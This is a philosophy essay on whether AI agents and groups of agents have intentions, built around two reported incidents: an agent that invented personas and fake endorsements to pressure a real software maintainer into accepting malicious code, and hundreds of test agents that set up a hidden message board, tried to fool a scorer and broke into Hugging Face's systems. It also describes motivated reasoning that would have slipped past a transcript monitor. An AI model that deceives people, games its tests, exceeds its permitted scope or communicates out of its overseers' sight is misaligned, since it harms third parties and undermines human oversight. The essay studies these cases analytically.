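Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI also did not tell it to stay off the open internet or avoid manipulating people, because it had thought models with safety training did not need such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also misled the agent into thinking it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behavior, since agents acted similarly in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

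### List's three conditions

On List's definition, the agent in this run was an intentional agent if it had beliefs and goals and could act on them. Its logs could provide evidence for or against each condition:

| Condition | What would show it | What would count against it | What the published record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The agent acts differently when its information changes | It carries on whatever it learns, or makes claims that have no effect on what it does | It changed tactics after a public challenge, but in later replays it often ignored evidence that the maintainer was real |
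| Goals | It tries different means to the same result and stops once it has the result | It repeats a routine whether or not the routine helps | It tried a code change, false endorsements and direct messages, but the record leaves open whether it would have stopped |
| Capacity to act on both | Its own choices have effects on its surroundings | A person chooses each step | It opened accounts and sent messages to real people, and nobody at AISI chose these steps |

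The third condition is the easiest to establish. AISI made the actions possible by allowing internet access and removing the filters, but its staff did not choose them, unlike the driver of a remote-controlled car, who chooses every turn.

The evidence for a goal is also fairly good. AISI explains the agent's conduct as an attempt to complete the task, which accounts for why it did such different things. A list of its commands would show that it submitted code and then invented people who liked the code, but not how the two were connected. Fourie treats the deception as anecdotal evidence of "instrumental goals", which are unprogrammed goals that help a system reach its programmed ones. Timing endorsements to look independent also involves arranging present steps around later ones, which is closer to a plan in Bratman's sense than anything the robot that rights bottles does.

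It is much harder to say what the agent believed, especially about the maintainer. In its reasoning, it called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. During a long task, an agent's history becomes too long for it to process at once, so the software periodically replaces it with a summary from which the agent continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code and corrected the wording that described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with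 the test and that the internet was real. In some trials they let Mythos 5 continue, while a simulator supplied the results of its actions. In others they asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But in all 25 trials with 16 additions, it continued to attack or prepare to attack. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 trials.

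Mythos 5's conduct suggests that it did not believe the maintainer was real, but its answers suggest that it did. Functionalism does not settle which evidence to rely on, because actions result from beliefs and goals together. An agent that knows its target is a real person and does not care will behave just like one that cares about people but thinks the target is simulated.

In 25 trials, the summary that gave Mythos 5 the facts about the maintainer also included an explicit ban. Mythos 5 refrained from attacking in 22 of them, so it could evidently use what the summary contained. The facts alone made no difference to whether it attacked. We would expect this of an agent that registered the facts and gave them little weight, but also of one that explained them away.

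Mythos 5 may also have had the right information when it answered questions but failed to apply it while working. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Similarly, a cook who can recite the fire regulations may still prop open a fire door on a busy evening, and we would normally say that she knows the rule. A gap between answers and conduct therefore does not show that an agent has no beliefs, but it does make it harder to say which belief lay behind a given act.

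That affects what the agent did intentionally. A soldier on exercise who fires live rounds, thinking they are blanks, fires intentionally but does not intentionally shoot anyone. If the agent intended anything, it intended to get the code accepted and to mislead whoever was reviewing it, because its endorsements could help only if the reviewer took them for other people's opinions. Whether it intended to mislead a real person depends on whether it thought the reviewer was one, and the evidence on that is mixed.

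### A system without a standing policy

French's test requires a decision structure, meaning roles, procedures and a standing policy that the act carries out. The run had rough equivalents of roles and procedures. AISI assigned the agent the role of attacker in an exercise. The surrounding software executed only the parts of the model's text written as commands, which served as a rule for telling the agent's acts from its deliberations. When the model considered adopting a new identity, that did not count as an act, just as a director who thinks about voting yes has not yet voted.

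It is less clear what could serve as the policy. One candidate is the rules the developer publishes for its model. In its constitution, for example, Anthropic asks Claude models to be honest and to avoid causing harm. Inventing people to get malicious code approved does not carry out that policy. So if the constitution is the standing policy, the agent fails French's test, and its deception looks unauthorised rather than intended.

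The same difficulty arose for a company whose written policies require lawful conduct, but the result is odder here. When a junior clerk at Gulf signs a cartel agreement without authority, we can say that the clerk intended Gulf to join the cartel and Gulf did not. In the AISI run, there is nobody inside the system to whom we could attribute the intention instead. Neither Anthropic's staff nor AISI's intended the deception, so under the test, the planning that went into the false endorsements would have been nobody's. A developer could also guarantee that its models never counted as intending to deceive anyone by publishing a rule against deception, however little effect the rule had.

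The task instructions could also count as the policy. They told the agent to find the protected data, and getting code into software that the network might use was a possible step towards finding it. AISI's staff intended a narrower scope, but they had not forbidden this route. The act therefore fits the policy, and the agent passes the test. But the result then depends on how carefully somebody wrote the prompt. If AISI had added one sentence against contacting outsiders, the same conduct would have failed the test, even though the agent would have had to work at least as hard to carry it out.

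For companies, it seemed better to identify the structure with whatever people in the company treat as binding. The nearest equivalent for a model is the policy it follows in practice, and AISI has gathered evidence about this too. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, each with a stated target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 percent of trials. When it did not try, it usually cited a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account, whereas several other models mostly said that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. This suggests that Mythos 5 followed a policy of doing whatever seemed likely to complete the task.

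A company's practice sets a standard because people in the company correct departures from it. In the worst run, the corrections came from people outside the system, the maintainer and AISI's security staff. Without any correction, the model's practice is only a regularity, and saying that its conduct fits that regularity means only that it behaved as it usually does. French's test then adds little to List's question of whether the system has a goal. A system would be a better candidate if one of its components checked proposed actions against a policy and blocked those that did not fit, because it could then have a policy and also violate it.

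### Whether language models have stable goals

A goal that lasted for a single run might satisfy List's definition. Anyone who attributes goals to Mythos 5 itself, rather than to one run of it, must also claim that something carries over from one run to the next.

The best-known evidence in favour comes from questionnaires. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a range of language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using a set of 500 possible outcomes. For each model, they then tried to assign every outcome a number, its utility, so that the model tended to choose the outcome with the higher number. No such assignment fits a model that answers at random. The numbers fit more capable models better, and those models also contradicted themselves less. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The researchers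 concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

Critics doubt that such answers reveal anything lasting. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested survey methods for measuring the cultural values of language models and found that the answers were highly unstable when the questions were presented differently. A forced choice can also make an indifferent model appear to have a preference. And a model trained on a great deal of human writing could reproduce a consistent ranking of outcomes without trying to bring any of them about, as an actor can answer a questionnaire in character.

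In its replays, AISI could compare models' answers with their conduct, which is not possible with a questionnaire. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in three models. With either question, the results show that a model's answers can be orderly and still predict its conduct poorly.

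Its conduct may be a better guide. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran a separate set of replays, restarting the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of them, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. In AISI's simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of trials, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent, and Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, in 0.3 percent. The models faced the same kinds of situation, so a difference as large as that between 60 percent and 0.3 percent must be due largely to the models themselves.

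However, the models may not differ in their goals. Anthropic's more recent models suspected much more often that their safety was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot rule out that they behaved better for that reason. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2 percent of trials. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of trials that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its figure may be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet. If two people differed in this way, we would say they had different beliefs, since someone who behaves well only when she thinks an inspector is present may have the same goals as someone who has not noticed the inspector.

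The starting point of the trials is another problem. The replays begin from a summary in which the agent has already chosen its target, and the simulated challenges begin from an account of failed attempts. A model that simply continued the story it was given would therefore look very persistent. This may explain part of the 83 percent, particularly as Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in only nine of its 43 original runs. It cannot explain all of it, because other models received the same story and dropped the attack.

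### Changing what an act is good for

A more direct way to identify a goal is to make the act useless for achieving it and see whether the system still performs the act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop definitions of intention along these lines. The idea is roughly as follows. Suppose an agent chooses a course of action π over an alternative π′ because it expects π to have the higher value:

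EU(π) > EU(π′)

The agent chose π in order to bring about an outcome X if the alternative would have been at least as good had X been certain to happen anyway:

EU(π′, with X guaranteed) ≥ EU(π)

Suppose that having the code accepted is worth 10 to the agent, that pressing the maintainer always works but takes effort worth −1, and that doing nothing achieves nothing. Pressing is then worth 9 and doing nothing 0. If the maintainer were going to accept the code anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and pressing still 9, so the agent would do nothing. The agent therefore pressed the maintainer in order to have the code accepted. Now suppose that pressing also upsets the maintainer, which the agent neither likes nor dislikes. If the maintainer were going to be upset anyway, pressing would still be worth 9 and doing nothing 0, so the agent would still press. It therefore did not press the maintainer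 in order to upset them. The definition matches Bratman's view of the runner, who foresees the wear on his sneakers but would run just the same if they were going to wear out anyway.

Ward and colleagues also use their definition to infer the intentions of systems, including language models, from their behaviour. To apply this to the AISI run, we could give the agent the protected data halfway through and see whether it stopped pressing the maintainer. If it did, that would be good evidence that it was deceiving the maintainer to get the data. If it went on inventing endorsements, we would have to look for another goal or conclude that it was following a pattern.

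The replays come close to this test in one respect. The added information was that the maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. A stranger's project could lead to the data only if a machine in the simulated network happened to use it, so the additions removed most of the reason for the attack as well as showing that it was harmful. An agent that understood this and cared only about the data should have looked for another route. Mythos 5 still attacked in every trial with all 16 additions. It may have thought it had no better route left, or it may have rejected the information. If neither is true, the attack made less sense as a means to its goal than the simple account of a ruthless problem-solver suggests.

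These definitions can help to identify what an agent intends, but they can't show that a system is an agent, because they assume that it has preferences and something like expectations. The formula implies that a thermostat turns on the heating in order to warm the room, because leaving the heating off would do just as well if the room were going to be warm anyway.

### The case that language models are not agents

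Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argue that it is not. As Fourie reports, they apply three conditions from enactivism, a school of thought that bases agency on the way living things are organised:

- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to say where it begins and ends.
- **Normativity.** Things can go well or badly for the system by standards that come from its own conditions of existence.
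- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system actively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings, and does not merely react to them.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. It maintains its own membrane, it dies without food, and it does the swimming itself. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that current language models do not meet these conditions and are therefore not agents.

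The AISI run weakens this conclusion mainly on the third condition. An AI agent that opens accounts and contacts strangers does more to direct its exchanges than a chatbot that waits for the next question, even though people started the run and could end it. The other two conditions still count against the agent. Engineers decide which model, tools and summaries make up "the agent", and its existence did not depend on finding the data, because the run would have ended sooner or later even if it had succeeded.

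Companies arguably meet these conditions better than language models do. A firm recruits new members as old ones leave, keeps records of who belongs to it, and goes bankrupt if it earns too little. An enactivist might therefore accept Gulf as an agent and reject Mythos 5, contrary to the suggestion that machines meet the criteria for agency more easily than companies do.

Someone who accepts List's definition will ask why an agent has to maintain its own existence. A person who has stopped eating and is indifferent to her own survival can still intend to finish a letter. An enactivist could answer that she is a living thing whose capacity to care about the letter developed from the need to stay alive. This account of how goals arise would show that Mythos 5 has no goals only if goals could arise in no other way, which functionalists deny.

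### Stated reasoning and board minutes

A model such as Mythos 5 writes out intermediate steps before it acts, which researchers call its chain of thought. Järviniemi and colleagues had access to the full text and say they could not have understood the incident without it. Such a text can seem to record what was decided and why, as a company's board minutes do.

People trust a company's minutes because someone who attended the meeting writes them, the directors approve them, those who disagree can have their dissent recorded, and staff then act on them. But minutes come after the decision, so the secretary can tidy up the reasons. A model's chain of thought comes before the act and partly shapes what the model writes next. However, no colleague who took part in the decision checks it, and it may leave out what actually drove the choice.

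In the 2026 findings, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in 11 to 57 percent of the transcripts of replays where models attacked, depending on the model. The other transcripts contain no sign that the model considered such harm. We can't infer from this that it intended the harm or that it was unaware of it, just as we can't tell whether a company's directors thought about a factory's neighbours if the minutes don't mention them.

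The reasons Mythos 5 did give were often bad. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it frequently answered that the maintainer was part of the exercise. It pointed out that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the only route it had found must be the intended one. The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument, all of which favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability does not explain them.

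Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which a conclusion that allows the task to go ahead shapes the argument for that conclusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* uses the same term for a problem it found in earlier incidents involving its own models. If they are right, the bad arguments are good evidence that the model was pursuing the task, though poor evidence of what it had found out about the maintainer. Similarly, we infer that a board was pursuing a merger when its minutes contain five weak arguments for the merger and none against it.

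A less suggestive explanation is that the model had practised on many security exercises, which are usually staged, and assumed that everyone it met was part of one. That would bias its arguments in the same direction without any influence from its goal. The longer Mythos 5 continued with the task, the more often it called the maintainer simulated, although the evidence had not changed. This favours the motivated reading, but a model that repeatedly reads its earlier claims might also become more confident in them, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Järviniemi and colleagues describe their evidence about the cause as relatively indirect, because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model.

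The agent's summaries resemble minutes more closely than its reasoning does. A later stage of the run has no memory of the earlier stages except the summary. In the original incident, the summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people, so an early mistake became part of the record from which the agent continued. Companies make the same kind of mistake. If the minutes of the workers' company wrongly recorded that an electrician had inspected the wiring, employees who joined later would have no reason to order another inspection.

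The replays are like correcting a company's minutes and watching what happens. In a well-run company, a correction changes what people do, which is one reason to treat the company's records as evidence of what it believes. Mythos 5 mostly obeyed a new order placed in its summary, but it kept attacking when the facts in the summary were corrected. Its records are therefore better evidence of what it was trying to do than of what it believed about the maintainer.

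This is a problem for anyone who supervises such a system by reading its reasoning. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, also during a security exercise, Mythos 5 justified its conduct by saying that its target was simulated. Anthropic found that its automated transcript monitor would probably not have flagged the run, because it would have accepted the justification. An auditor who read only a company's minutes could make the same mistake, but she can also interview the directors separately and compare their accounts. When AISI's researchers questioned Mythos 5 separately from the task, it often told them that the attack would harm a real person.

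## The seven hundred AI agents that joined one attack

The agent that deceived the software maintainer worked alone, using identities it had made up. Earlier the same month, hundreds of AI agents in a test at OpenAI found one another and broke into another company's computers together. Whether each was an intentional agent is as debatable here as it was for Mythos 5. Even if each was, that doesn't settle whether the group was also an intentional agent.

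OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It gave each agent a program with a known flaw and told it to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data, the flag. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. The test's designers estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of the programs, it was impossible to get the flag through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them discovered they could leave messages for the others in a shared store of software packages.

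OpenAI let two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research work on its premises to study the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

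### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. METR later found that they seemed mainly to want to know how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag, so they wanted a way to fool it. OpenAI had not included any such check, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

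The agents' actions are easier to explain if we attribute a false belief to them, as with the robot that tries to lift a bottle in a photograph. Otherwise it is hard to see why they attacked another company to solve a problem that did not exist. But each agent could have held the belief separately, so the mistake is not evidence of a group mind.

Their motives varied too. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model identified an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. On French's account, mixed motives would not matter, since Gulf could have one reason for joining the cartel while each executive had his own. But Gulf had a decision structure, and the agents would need something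 like one for the same to be true of them.

### Roles, vetoes and promises

The agents had roles. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those issued on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Other agents recruited volunteers, "owned" shared files or, during the attack, assigned attackers to different lines of work.

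The agents also had a rough procedure for settling questions. An agent could post a hold or a veto, or announce a planned action and wait for objections. In one case, a team had stored a modified copy of a target program, and only the copy's owner was supposed to write to the store. The copy disappeared and the owner did not respond. A teammate considered whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the copy missing, and looked up what another agent had done in a similar case. It then announced a countdown and uploaded a backup when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it and held off making changes.

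Nobody had written these rules for the agents, so they fit the view that a decision structure consists of whatever members treat as binding. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering and the first complied, although they were working through a system that agents had hacked. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none that tried to. Some agents raised the alarm on the board instead, treating it as the proper authority to report to.

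The procedure often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and then went ahead. Another complained that many agents were ignoring a hold, and a third found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold. On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had issued an instruction. Nineteen agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day.

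Some agents kept commitments even when doing so could hurt them. Many of the board's projects needed volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' chances of passing. One agent promised to try taking down its own target program, then tried to delay the experiment for two hours. Another reminded it of its promise and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent decided to go ahead, citing "continuity and fairness". Its commitment resisted reconsideration, as Bratman thinks intentions should, but it was one agent's promise to others, like a worker's promise to stay on strike.

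### Closer to a strike than to a trade union

On French's account, the board as a whole intended the attack only if something counts as its decision to attack. Nothing METR describes clearly does. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and, the next morning, a way to make the company's servers disclose files. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and a third opened a place on the board to organise the work. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. The coordinator that had sent so many assignments was not one of the attack's main organisers.

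The attack looks more like joint action than a corporate decision. Gulf's rules determine whose votes commit Gulf, whereas the agents' rules let them block one another's proposals but did not determine when the board had committed itself to anything. The agents had a common aim, knew that others shared it and fitted their plans together, which is roughly what Bratman requires for joint action. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one other called the attack malicious and stayed out of it.

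List and Pettit would also ask whether anything kept the board's judgments consistent. There is some evidence that something did. When the agents' computing environments began to reset without warning, one early theory was that they had run out of memory. Other agents posted counterexamples, the theory lost support, and one agent built an automatic log to test rival explanations. A rational agent should treat evidence this way, but scientists in different laboratories do too, and few people regard a scientific field as an agent. The agents on the board could also disagree without contradicting any official view, because the board had no procedure for adopting one.

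A smaller project is a better candidate for a group intention. On 9 July, agents that were about to finish tried to set traps that would send information about the scorer to the board after the agents had stopped running. Interest faded, but the coordinator revived the project and put a series of agents in charge of it. They recruited other agents that were near the end of their budgets, and early on 11 July one of these recruits sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The project outlived the agents that started it, much as the workers' company went on training people after its workforce had changed. But because one coordinator did so much to sustain it, the coordinator's intention may explain what happened as well as a group's intention would.

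METR's evidence is incomplete. It searched the transcripts for team structures and large joint projects, but had little time to read the results. AI models did most of the analysis, and METR warns that they may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's instructions, but METR did not investigate this. METR also does not describe any vote on linked questions, so we do not know what the agents would have done if their majority votes had contradicted one another. On the published evidence, the attack was joint action, although some teams on the board came closer to being group agents.

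### When AI models vote

Groups of AI models can face the discursive dilemma too. In the following constructed example, three models review a change to a company's software. They agree that the company should reject the change if and only if it is malicious or faulty:

| | Malicious? | Faulty? | Reject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model 3 | No | No | No |
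| Majority | No | No | Yes |

If the company has the models vote on each possible problem, it accepts the change, although two of the three models would reject it. If the models vote only on whether to reject the change, the company rejects it but cannot tell the programmer what is wrong with it.

If the three models are copies of one model, are given the same code, and always give the answer to which they assign the highest probability, they will all give the same answers. Every majority is then unanimous, and the group is exactly as consistent as each copy.

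Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies may differ. But with three voters, the contradiction arises only if each row of answers in the table comes from a different voter. If each copy independently gives these sets of answers with probabilities a, b and c, the chance of a contradiction is:

6abc

The factor of 6 is the number of ways to assign the three sets of answers to the three copies, one set to each. The chance is highest, at about 22 percent, when each set has a probability of one third. If each copy finds no problem 90 percent of the time and gives each of the other two sets 5 percent of the time, the chance is only about 1.4 percent.

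Agreement among copies makes the group more coherent but weakens one argument that it has a mind of its own. List and Pettit rely on cases in which a group's view differs from its members' views. If every copy thinks the change is faulty, their agreement gives us no reason to attribute a further view to the group. "The group thinks it is faulty" could just be shorthand for what the copies think, as Quinton believed of claims about the working class. The group could still be an agent, just as the workers' company would still be one if its members talked until they agreed.

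Agreement among the copies is also weak evidence that they are right. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters judge independently, but copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes. The agents on the July board widely and mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they got the flag, so a vote would probably have confirmed the error.

Although those agents ran on the same model, they had different tasks, budgets and histories, and they disagreed about which risks to take. If three copies each saw different evidence about the software change, they could easily split as the models in the table do. The dilemma depends on how alike the copies' answers are, and a shared model does not guarantee similar answers.

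### How many agents there were

If copies are similar enough, we might say they are one agent running in many places. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine that a Claude agent makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a household's internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and three months later the FBI arrives because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The 18 Claudes started out identical but may each have had their own task and memory. It is unclear whether they were one agent or 18, and whether the other companies' models were part of the same agent.

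The number of agents that attacked Hugging Face depends on what we count. There were two if we count models, which are the sets of numbers, called weights, that training produces. There were about 700 if we count running instances. We could also count personas, the names and characters that AI systems present to others, but Mythos 5 used several in a single run. Arbel and colleagues want to count units with stable, coherent goals. They argue that no model, instance or thread reliably corresponds to such a unit, because a whole cluster of AI systems may share one goal or have competing ones.

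The intentions in the July attack seem to belong to individual instances. The agent that hesitated over its promise was weighing its own chances against the interests of other agents, most of which ran on the same model. One agent's discovery did not affect what the others did until somebody posted it. For a functionalist, a belief that plays its role in only one instance belongs to that instance. Lasting traits, such as how readily Mythos 5 attacks outsiders, belong more naturally to the model.

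Even an instance does not always have clear boundaries. When an agent's environment reset, the agent lost its recent memories but its messages stayed on the board. One agent later found its own messages and could not remember sending them.

Staff changes also raise questions about a company's identity, but the law settles many of them. Gulf would remain the same legal person, with the same property, contracts and debts, even if it replaced all its staff. Pfeiffer's retired employees could dispute only whether it was the same company in some other sense.

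The board had no legal identity, but some of its practices survived a change of members. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time, and all eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators had stopped by then. Activity dropped, but another coordinator was at work on 13 July, and a later set of agents found the board and adopted its practice of signing messages.

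Agents had also built an earlier board, which began in May when one that needed a file left a note asking others to upload it. OpenAI erased that board on 6 July by replacing the package store. OpenAI reports that two days later, agents running on a model trained while the old board existed found a new way to leave messages. If their training had taught them to look for one another, erasing the group's records was not enough to stop them from leaving messages.

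A company usually replaces its staff gradually, and newcomers learn from their colleagues what the written rules leave out. But an operator can move a whole group of AI agents to a new model overnight, leaving only their records. The group's plans would survive if the new agents read and acted on those records, but the new model might carry out the same plan in a very different way, since models behaved very differently from one another in AISI's trials.

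### A company run by AI systems

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal solution to the counting problem: an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, owned by identifiable people but run by AI systems. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The A-corp is meant to provide both "thin" identity, which ties an AI system's actions to a human, and "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting unit with coherent goals that the law could reward or punish.

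The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. An act would legally count as the A-corp's only if it had the certificate, so this requirement is a kind of recognition rule in French's sense. In July, the agents invented something similar when they began to sign instructions, but their signatures identified only another agent, not a human owner. A certificate also works better for contracts and payments than for break-ins, since an intruder doesn't need to present one.

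The certificate provides thin identity. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge because AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager would have a strong reason to share control only with systems whose goals match its own. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and fail, and each survivor would pursue a coherent set of goals.

The agents in July were much less careful about whom they trusted. They gave stolen credentials and working tools to anyone who could read the board, often without any benefit to their own tasks. But managers with assets to lose might behave differently, because the July agents had no property to protect, and some of them became more careful about identity after impersonation caused trouble.

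The survival part of the argument resembles Friedman's defence of the theory of the firm. If competition removes incoherent A-corps, the remaining ones will behave as if they had coherent goals. This may be enough for fines to influence them, which is what Arbel and colleagues want. But it would not show that an A-corp has goals beyond those of the AI systems that run it.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, doubts that AI systems are comparable to companies. He points out that companies consist of humans and that we can trace their decisions to human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI system may be opaque even to its makers. He worries that developers could use an electronic person to avoid responsibility, and that ordering it to pay damages would be an empty formality if it owned nothing. An A-corp would have assets and named owners, which answers part of this worry. Chesterman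 would allow corporate structures for AI systems if any limits on liability were transparent.

His contrast is more about accountability than intention. Tracing the decision of the workers' company to its employees' votes does not show that any employee had the company's intention.

### Companies with human and AI members

A company could also use people and AI systems together. Suppose the workers' company asks an electrician whether the danger is serious, an engineer whether the safety measure would work, and an AI model whether the employees can bear the loss of pay. All three answer yes, so the company gives up the pay rise.

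On French's account, the model is a player if the company's chart gives it a role and the company's rules let its answer settle the question. If an accountant uses the model like a calculator and then signs off on the answer, the accountant is the player and the model is equipment. Either way, the company followed its procedure, and it acted intentionally if the decision also carried out its policy. Werhane was willing to call even Robotron, which has no human members, an intentional system.

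The difference matters more to List and Pettit, because they hold that a company's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes, given the procedure. Suppose the model's supplier updates it overnight and it now answers no. The company keeps the pay rise, although no human has changed their mind. The theory allows us to describe the model either as a member whose attitude has changed, in which case supervenience holds, or as machinery whose software is part of the procedure, in which case the procedure has changed.

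Pettit's account of membership helps to decide whether an AI agent is a member of a group or part of its machinery. Members think of the group's decisions as their own, and they can put its plans ahead of their own views. Some agents on the July board seemed to do this. They wrote of what "we" should do, and one reasoned that it should "obey collective" when others wanted it to sacrifice its chances. They may have picked up such language from human writing, so their actions are better evidence than their words. A model that only answers the question about pay looks like machinery. It would look more like a member if it noticed that its new answer conflicted with what the company had told its insurer, and raised the problem with the electrician and the engineer.

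People in such a company could also lose their part in its decisions. If the employees approved whatever the model recommended, they would be like a shell company's directors. The company's records would show that its human members had approved every decision. But unless the employees were prepared to reject the model's recommendations, the plans might be the model's, if it could have plans at all.
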